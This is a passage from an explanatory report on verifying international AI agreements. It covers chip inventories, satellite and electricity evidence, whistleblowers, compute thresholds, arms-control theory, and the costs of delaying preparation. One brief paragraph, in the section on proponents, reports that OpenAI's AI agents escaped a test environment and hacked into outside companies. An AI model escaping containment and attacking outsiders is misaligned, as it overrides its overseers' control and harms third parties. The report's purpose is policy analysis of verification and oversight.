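The test counts 22 or more as a match, so 50 examples were plenty. But the fingerprint appeared only in answers to maths questions, not general ones, so a tester would have to ask about the right subject.

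Model fingerprinting helps little with a model that nobody outside the project has seen. According to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a tester needs the model's weights or at least the ability to send it questions. *Stemma* (2026) needs only ordinary text answers from the suspect model, but assumes that its owner has not changed the model or its interface to defeat the test. A secret project could refuse access. Even if a spy obtained a copy, the test would correctly find no relation to any known model if the copied model had been trained from scratch. It also would not reveal how much compute the project had used or where its chips were.

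### How reliable are human sources?

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies need little preparation, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that intelligence gathering from human sources could be in place within a year. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects, and proposes rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

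*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from this scheme. Three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing its customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. But these whistleblowers were reporting a company to its own government. Someone who reports a secret state project may have to flee the country, which is why Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A state could also prevent its staff from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues think regular in-person interviews could partly solve this.

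A secret project's chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a project with 50 people would have a 39% chance of exposure and one with 500 would have a 99% chance. The 1% is only an illustration, since a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Still, evidence from insiders should weaken more slowly than satellite evidence as sites shrink, because a project that needs a hundred times fewer chips doesn't need a hundred times fewer researchers.

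Human sources are also the main way to verify a ban on research. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. No physical search would find a cluster that small. But inspectors could interview many of the people important to the most advanced research, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. As AI takes over the research, fewer people will need to know about a secret project.

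Nobody has measured how well these methods would work for AI, and their record elsewhere is mixed. Intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, then wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had restarted it. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because the only conspicuous physical things it needs are data centres and chips, and it needs relatively few of them.

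Lie detector results could help inspectors decide whom to interview again, but they couldn't justify an accusation. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs to screen their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for this. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 researchers lie about working on a secret project, and a test flags 80% of liars and 10% of honest people. It would flag about 1,000 people, only eight of whom had lied.

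Short-notice inspections could confirm a tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand one at any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so there is no record of how a government would respond.

### What would be lost without chip records?

A chip inventory limits how much compute inspectors might have missed, because a hidden project can't have more chips than the records leave unaccounted for. A satellite search that finds nothing sets no such limit, and neither does a lack of whistleblower reports. These other kinds of evidence are good at proving that a secret site exists but poor at ruling one out.

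The inventory, however, is the only one of these that depends directly on who makes the chips:

| Evidence | If chipmaking spreads outside the agreement | If 1,000 H100-equivalents are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Misses the new makers' chips | Needs an almost exact count |
| Satellite images | Still useful | Rarely reveal the site |
| Electricity records | Still useful where inspectors trust the data | Need thousands of inspections a year |
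| Model tests | Still useful | Still useful, but only on models that testers can reach |
| Human sources | Still useful | Somewhat weaker |

If new chipmakers stayed outside an agreement, satellites could therefore partly replace the chip inventory, but only while a dangerous system needed a large site. If software progresses as fast as the earlier estimates suggest, 10,000 H100s could be enough for such a system within 18 months to three years. In countries that shared electricity records honestly, inspectors might be able to use them to keep searching for a few more years, but after that they would depend mostly on information from people.

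Using several methods together helps, but less than it would if they were independent. If satellites and insiders each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a project, it would escape both 49% of the time. A government that disguises its buildings well probably also chooses its staff carefully, so the project's chance of escaping both would be higher.

Chip records make the other methods more useful because inspectors then know what to look for. Running 50,000 missing H100s, for example, would take about 65 megawatts. Inspectors could look for one site of that size, or several smaller ones, and question the people who sold, moved and installed the chips.

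## Did the window ever exist?

Governments could count AI chips and watch the largest data centres today, but they can't yet verify what the chips are computing. The window is therefore a period when conditions favour verification, though no complete system works yet. The objection most likely to defeat the closing-window argument is that rival states will refuse the transparency verification needs. If they do, it won't matter how long inspectors can trace chips. Two other objections, that compute is a poor guide to risk and that AI is just ordinary computing, narrow the argument to systems that take a lot of AI chips to build. Earlier warnings of a closing window were mostly too vague to prove right or wrong.

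### Is compute a good guide to risk?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that compute thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In about two years, the average score of the best small models (up to 13 billion weights) on a public leaderboard had risen from 39% to 77%. Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

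These examples compare the size of models, not the compute used to train them. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP that Ansari gives for BLOOM.

Hooker's criticism of the thresholds themselves is stronger. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The US executive order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. One model exceeded that threshold sixfold without seeming much more dangerous than earlier ones, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of its training data.

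Developers can also improve a model without another large training run:

- Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main training run, and 14% in the largest ordinary case known to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*.
- With distillation, a developer could train a large model above a threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model below the threshold. Ansari takes this example from work by Pistillo and Villalobos.
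- A model can also use more compute when it answers, for example by writing many answers and choosing the best. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that this can add new abilities without a new training run.

Heim and Koessler estimate that improvements made after the main training run can be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. If software otherwise improves 3× a year, a one-off gain of that size would make a small site sufficient 1.5 to 2.7 years sooner.

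Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve only as a first filter. More training compute tends to make a model better at predicting its data, better prediction tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". But developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. Regulators can then test the models that exceed a compute threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, whether or not they have caused any harm.

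The filter can tolerate a fair amount of error. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That is no longer quite true, since GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute. But GPT-5 still used about 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, so the filter would catch both models.

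However, this reply defends domestic regulation better than it defends a treaty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is what a ban on large training runs does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends such limits because tests of a model's abilities can't reveal dangers that nobody has thought to test for. It concedes that better algorithms will erode any fixed limit, and recommends letting regulators change the limit quickly.

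A treaty can work even if compute is a poor guide to the risk of any particular model. If most runs above the limit would have produced harmless models, the ban blocks a lot of harmless work but is still safe. It fails only if someone can build a dangerous system below the limit or with hidden chips. Hooker's proposed alternative, a threshold that adjusts each year to catch the top few per cent of new models, would rise as the leaders used more compute, but a treaty against a fixed level of danger needs a threshold that falls.

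The loopholes also matter less if an agreement limits all training rather than just released models. Such an agreement would cover the large model used for distillation, even if nobody released it. Using extra compute when running a model requires chips, so a chip inventory limits it even though a training threshold doesn't.

The most serious loophole is an existing model that is already nearly dangerous. If it took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, fine-tuning it with 1% as much compute would take 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights. The weak link between compute and risk would defeat the whole argument only if a few hundred or a few thousand chips were enough to build the forbidden system, either from scratch or from an existing model.

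### Is AI just ordinary computing?

In *It's just distributed computing: Rethinking AI governance*, Mueller (2024) denies that AI is a separate technology that governments can regulate. Mueller argues that what people call AI is a collection of uses for computing devices, networks, data and software, and that the problems people blame on it appeared earlier with the internet. After examining five proposals for governing AI, Mueller concludes that governing it "means total control of distributed computing" and would regulate specific applications instead.

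Regulating applications wouldn't solve the treaty problem. A state that secretly builds a forbidden system is unlikely to register how it uses the system, and by then the system already exists. A treaty can also be limited to systems that take a very large number of AI chips to build, rather than governing everything called AI.

Astral Codex Ten points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary laptops and phones don't contain one. It compares Plan A's chip rules with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Those rules annoy doctors and patients, but they haven't required surveillance of the whole population.

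The Plan A team estimates that one frontier model would need 5–10% of the world's phones and PCs today. If the compute needed for the same ability falls 3× a year, the share would be 0.2–0.4% after three years, which is still millions of devices. After six years it would be about 0.01%, or several hundred thousand devices. Someone would still have to coordinate them over slow connections, but Mueller's objection would be much stronger by then. The team also worries that factories might make far more consumer devices. If production were on course to reach twice today's level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, the team would tax the devices or redesign their chips so that they couldn't train AI.

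Gaming cards are a more immediate problem. Harack and colleagues concede that the most powerful cards are nearly as capable as AI chips, and that an agreement might have to cover them or limit what they can do. The cards' main disadvantage is slow data exchange, which matters less as developers learn to train with less communication. Covering the best gaming cards would apply the agreement to many more owners, but it would still leave out nearly all of the world's computers.

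Ansari calls Mueller's position the strongest sceptical one, and thinks large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. The research organisation RAND gives an example in which someone splits BLOOM's training into 58 runs of 10²² FLOP to keep each one below a reporting threshold. Inspectors could still add up runs on rented AI chips if the cloud companies shared their records. Mueller's objection would defeat the argument if ordinary devices could train a dangerous system, but at present they can't.

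### Would rival states let inspectors in?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on weapons when agreements to limit them could leave everyone better off. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors might also learn how to attack the state. A deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side too great a military advantage, and sometimes no deal can do both.

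Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Leaving out a discount for future gains, a state has no reason to arm in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, τ the chance that the other side detects the attempt, S the total benefit of avoiding an arms race or war, G the gain from successful cheating and k the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 20%, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. The deal then needs a detection chance of about 38%. If satellites and spies provide only 20%, the parties need inspections. But inspections can change the other side of the bargain, because a government that has seen its rival's weaknesses may gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal.

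Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In their account, Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept general arms limits without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

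AI data centres create the same conflict. Daley explains that an inspector who checks a training run might also learn how quickly a country can bring more compute into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites it uses for national security work. Future AI systems might extract even more from stored inspection records, so a government has to consider what its rival could learn from those records years later.

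*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) applies a framework by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that rates technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. Technologies are hardest to monitor when their military and civilian uses look alike and they are widely used. Inspectors need more access to tell similar uses apart, and when the technology is widely used, that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

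Hickey thinks general-purpose AI models have both problems, but considers compute the most promising input for telling their uses apart. Daley places AI data centres between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, in which the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Where a data centre belongs depends on what the agreement asks inspectors to check:

| What inspectors check | Can they tell forbidden from permitted? | How widely is the technology used? | Result |
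|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Fairly easily | Narrowly | Limits checked mostly from outside |
| Large warships | Easily | Widely | Limits checked by spies |
| Nuclear fuel plants | With difficulty | Narrowly | States accepted inspections |
| Biological facilities | With difficulty | Widely | No standing verification system |
| Number of AI chips at a site | Fairly easily | Widely | No agreement yet |
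| What the AI chips compute | With difficulty | Widely | No agreement yet |

Counting chips is therefore more like counting warships, although inspectors have to enter the building. Checking computations is more like inspecting a biological laboratory. An agreement that limited only the number of chips at each site would expose fewer secrets but would also forbid a lot of harmless work.

Better technology doesn't settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year didn't cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects a similar cycle for AI, in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand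 more access.

### What Harack and colleagues found

The most thorough reply comes from Harack and colleagues, who deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions in 2025. Developers can split training between small sites with little loss, algorithms may improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work too. They still rated several kinds of agreement as verifiable:

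| Agreement | If implemented in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data-centre computing | No | Yes |
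| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that were already verifiable don't stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Regulating data-centre computing could. Harack and colleagues agreed with the sceptics that such regulation couldn't be verified in 2025, but thought it could be by 2030. Five years of work starting now would end in late 2031, just before the earliest of Ansari's closing dates.

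They propose to solve the secrecy problem with a jointly inspected data centre, which would check confidential records and report only whether the work had followed the rules. The hashes that tie those records to the actual work could come from security features in recent AI chips or from new network hardware. Harack and colleagues think external devices might take only months of focused work to design and install, whereas new on-chip mechanisms would take years.

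They also suggest keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors are less likely to see it by accident. They propose research into monitored data centres in shipping containers for armed forces that won't reveal where their computers are. The owners could move these containers to undisclosed places.

Daley thinks it is unproven that any system could keep compliance data separate from secrets when a state is trying to extract those secrets. Harack and colleagues also assume that governments want an agreement enough to pay for verification. A government that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent may not even want to give its rival advance notice of a training run. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better technology can raise the chance of detecting cheating and limit the secrets that inspections reveal, but it does little to increase S, the benefit both sides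 expect from a deal. If the leading governments never see a large enough benefit, preparing verification achieves little. A serious accident could quickly change their minds, but they couldn't quickly make up the five years of engineering.

### Have earlier warnings come true?

Warnings that compute would become harder to govern are at least as old as Shavit's 2023 paper. Soon after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models in September 2024, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that decentralised training and extra compute at the time of use both threatened threshold rules. Others concerned chips already sold or export controls:

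| Date | Warning | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Shavit: customers already have hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features | About 50 million H100-equivalents exist, and no verification feature is known to withstand a state |
| February 2024 | Sastry and colleagues: cheaper, more decentralised training makes compute less governable | The largest run over the ordinary internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known run |
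| July 2024 | Hooker: fixed thresholds will probably fail | The US threshold ended in January 2025, while the EU's remains |
| April 2025 | Anthropic: the time for export controls is now | Chipmaking is still concentrated, but the US has loosened some controls and China limits imports |
| April 2026 | Ansari: the window ends between about 2032 and 2036 | Too early to tell |

Shavit's warning has come true most clearly. In 2023 governments missed the chance to register a fairly small stock of AI chips and require security features before the boom. But even 500,000 H100s from 2023 would be only about 1% of today's stock, though still enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. The problem of legacy chips looks more like one that recurs every year than a single deadline that governments have already missed.

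The warnings about thresholds have a mixed record. The US threshold ended because a new president revoked the executive order that set it, not because better algorithms had made it useless. When Hooker wrote, no model in use had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 has since used about five times that much, so the largest training runs have grown even as smaller models have improved.

A sceptic could fairly say that the conditions that were supposedly disappearing in 2023 are still mostly in place. That is a good reason to doubt claims that verification will soon be impossible, but most of the warnings described a trend and gave no closing date, so they haven't failed as predictions. The most important trend is the narrowing gap between the minimum dangerous compute and the amount a state could hide. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody knows the minimum and so nobody can say how much the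 gap has narrowed since 2023.

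## Which steps cannot wait?

Governments should start by recording who buys each new AI chip, getting reporting circuits into the next chip designs and protecting the most capable models from theft. Later effort can't fully make up for a lost sales record, a missed chip generation or a stolen model. Research on verification equipment is easier to restart, since starting late only delays the results. But the research could take five years, so waiting could still leave inspectors without tools when they need them. Off-switches and other strong controls over chips can wait.

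### What do proponents want?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. A few days later, the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

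The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that the tools would have to include some means of verification, but the signatories didn't say which tools to build.

The Institute for Progress has the most detailed answer. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, to lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would decide what inspectors need to verify and by when, pay research teams, and give them AI hardware to test and attack. It would also coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre, probably through a series of pilots.

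Some of the money would go to prizes. In the most ambitious contest, each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others, for example to run only inference. Teams could win by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated. The Institute for Progress concedes that no contest could match an attack by a state's best intelligence services.

Smaller prizes would suit well-defined problems such as faster zero-knowledge proofs. An earlier industry-funded competition, ZPrize, paid out over $4 million and produced average speedups of 2.3 to 11.3 times. Cankaya's example for a very large model uses 1,000 chips to produce proofs, and a tenfold speedup would cut that to 100.

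The institute also wants intelligence agencies to get better at finding foreign compute. If governments made a deal before the new technology was ready, these agencies would probably have to do much of the checking.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart had already listed six things that need an early start in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*:

- **Guarantee processors:** one to three years to add them to existing servers, or two to five years to build the functions into new chips and for those chips to spread.
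- **A data centre that both sides trust:** possibly years of joint work, because any of the many hardware suppliers could have hidden a backdoor.
- **Existing chips:** governments would track them and encourage small owners to move theirs into large data centres.
- **The chip supply chain:** governments would track production closely enough to rule out secret factories.
- **Inference-only chips:** at least two years to develop and test, plus time for mass production.
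- **Security for model weights:** possibly many years to protect them against the most capable states.

This list dates from November 2024. If engineers had started then and kept going, the first guarantee processors for existing servers could have been ready between late 2025 and late 2027. Instead, the known projects had stopped by early 2026.

Inference-only chips are the most doubtful item. MIRI's *Summary* notes that companies now sell chips specialised for inference, but that a determined state might still train models on them. Scher and Thiergart concede that preventing this may be impossible.

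### How much money is there?

The Institute for Progress puts a price on only some of its proposals:

| Proposal | Money |
|---|---|
| A stronger CAISI | At least $84 million a year, for all its work |
| Hardware for researchers to test and attack | Over $3 million for a rack, perhaps tens of millions for an ideal cluster |
| Research funded by the National Science Foundation | Could use part of $1.5 billion already set aside for its X-Labs programme over ten years |
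| Prizes, the verifiable data centre, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, intelligence work and a chip register | No amount stated |

The $1.5 billion for X-Labs supports many kinds of science, and the institute only suggests verification as one use. Far less money is known to have gone to verification itself, including $4 million for guarantee processors in 2024. Lucid's pilot, inside a government-funded institute, covers 16 chips.

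The field is also short of people. The Institute for Progress says that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Hiring another 50 at $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, so training them would probably be harder than funding them.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for governments and companies to choose which claims they most want to verify. This step is useful and takes almost no resources. Some tools work for several claims, but others work for only one, so without that choice a team could spend years on a tool that no agreement needs.

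### What would a delay do?

The table compares the downside of acting early if the window turns out to be wide with the downside of waiting if it turns out to be narrow.

| Step | Effect of delay | Cost if the window is wide | Loss if it is narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Some become impossible to recover | Paperwork and some commercial secrecy | More chips that inspectors can't trace |
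| Reporting circuits in the next chips | That generation never gets them | Design work and possible flaws | Millions more chips to retrofit |
| Security for model weights | Nobody can undo a theft | Low, because it also stops ordinary spying | Copies that inspectors can't find |
| Finding existing chips | Dearer | Staff and inspections | A larger hidden stock |
| Retrofit pilots | Later | Equipment that may become outdated | No good way to check known chips |
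| A verifiable data centre | Later | A large bill for a design that may age | A first full test during a real agreement |
| Test standards | Later | Staff time and later revisions | Disputes over which devices to trust |
| Talks between governments | Later | Officials' time | Equipment that the other side rejects |

Production records are fairly safe because factories need them for their own business, but resale records disappear. If governments began to register new chips at the end of 2027 instead of now, about 76 million more H100-equivalents would be on the market unregistered, at the present growth rate. If it cost $20 to record each chip's serial number and trace the chip to its owner, registering the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2026 would cost about $120 million. This would add 0.05% to the price of a $40,000 chip.

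Weight security belongs near the top because theft defeats two kinds of verification. A thief gets a dangerous model without the training run that inspectors are looking for, and can then run copies on far fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that keeping the weights in a few secure places may be the only way to monitor how anyone uses a model. According to the Institute for Progress, AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing weights. It cites a RAND estimate that a small secure data centre would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale one $277–345 million. The secure data centre would be a separate building from the verifiable one, because verification equipment can give attackers extra ways in.

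The location of new data centres is also hard to change later, since choosing another site costs little before construction but a great deal afterwards. Scher and Thiergart, like Harack and colleagues, advise keeping new data centres away from sensitive military facilities.

The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that without groundwork "it will be too late", and that governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. This is too strong for inspections, which MIRI thinks could begin almost immediately, but it could be right about research. Harack and colleagues expect the work to take five years. If it began now, it would end just before the earliest date Ansari gives for the window closing, but if it began two years from now, it would end in late 2033. Delaying a step can therefore do as much harm as making it impossible.

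### Is it worth preparing for an agreement that may never come?

Ignoring costs other than money, an early start is worthwhile if

p × B > C

where C is the extra cost of starting now, B the benefit of a working agreement, and p the chance that the early start makes the difference between having one and not. This p is much smaller than the chance that governments want an agreement, because verification might be ready anyway or might fail despite the early start.

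Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments want a deal like Plan A, in line with its team's estimate, and, if they do, a 50% chance that they want it before a research programme started late would be ready. Suppose also that, in that case, a programme started early has a 30% chance of producing something that works. The product, p, is 1.5%. A programme costing $500 million would then break even if the agreement were worth $33 billion, which is about the cost of the hardware in three or four very large data centres. An agreement that prevented a catastrophe would be worth far more, so the programme would probably be a good investment even if p were ten times smaller.

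B is the weak point in this calculation because it could be negative. Better verification might encourage governments to limit AI that would have been harmless, and the Institute for Progress warns that slowing AI could delay medical cures and economic growth. The institute nevertheless expects verification to make agreements less restrictive. Governments could then limit only the most dangerous work, whereas without verification, those that wanted a deal soon would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Both effects seem plausible, and which one is larger probably depends on who is in power when the tools are ready.

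Some of the work would be useful even without a treaty. A sales register helps catch smugglers, and securing model weights protects companies from theft. AI companies could also use verification among themselves, for example to prove that none of them trains models on data about making viruses more dangerous.

The calculation supports finishing designs early, but not buying all the equipment early. Monitoring devices made for today's servers may not fit those of 2030, so governments could pay for pilots now and leave mass production until an agreement looks likely. By then they would need a tested design and a factory ready to make it, because Scher and Thiergart expect some monitoring equipment to take months to years to mass-produce.

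### What do critics fear?

Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules Orwellian. An Astral Codex Ten article treats them as ordinary industrial regulation. Its rough guess is that they would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance and raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent. A chip expert consulted for the article put the starting point at the 20th percentile, which would make the change much bigger.

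The article concedes one serious loss of freedom. From 2030, Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A sales register doesn't require such a ban, so governments can start the register without deciding whether they want the rest of Plan A.

The fear that the tools will outlive their purpose is harder to answer. Astral Codex Ten admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it. A register of chip owners could help a future government punish a company it disliked. Legislators could reduce this risk by giving the register an expiry date and limiting who may use it, but they can't make a circuit expire once it is inside millions of chips. This is another reason to start with circuits that only report.

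The burden would also be heavier for small owners. A large cloud company already knows where its chips are, but a university with 50 chips might need new staff to comply. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or cheap access to shared computing for small owners who give up their own hardware. This would make inspections easier but make researchers more dependent on a few large data centres. They also suggest centralising chips through stricter export controls, which they acknowledge could speed up China's own chip production.

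### Have governments started?

Governments have begun to talk about AI safety, but they have made little visible progress on verifying compute. In the United States, much of the debate is about domestic law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory of the July letter, called in September for outside evaluators inside AI companies, a slower pace, and coordination with China without looser export controls. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed this in November with five principles for legislation:

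- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders test and audit them
- evaluators work inside the companies
- speed limits prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- government and industry manage the overall pace

Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". An American speed limit would not bind Chinese companies, so the United States could keep it more easily if it could verify a similar limit in China.

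Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". After the September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The same objection applies to a verification consortium that depends on AI companies for hardware and expertise, because those companies would help design the equipment that monitors them. Independent attackers should therefore test the equipment and publish what they find.

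On 9 November, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results. But it contains no measures on chips or compute, and its common standards are for evaluating models. Its most useful promise for verification is that governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protect them from retaliation.

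The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories to the declaration, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies. The Dutch list includes the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Japan, another major exporter of chipmaking tools, but not Taiwan or South Korea. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth.

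The United States and China have their own talks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the September summit in Washington as ending without a formal AI agreement, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods of testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

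None of these publicly reported commitments would let either side check the other's compute. The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they would accept, and whether they would inspect each other directly or through a third party. They could discuss this without agreeing to any limit on AI. Engineers could then avoid spending years building a design that one side was certain to reject.
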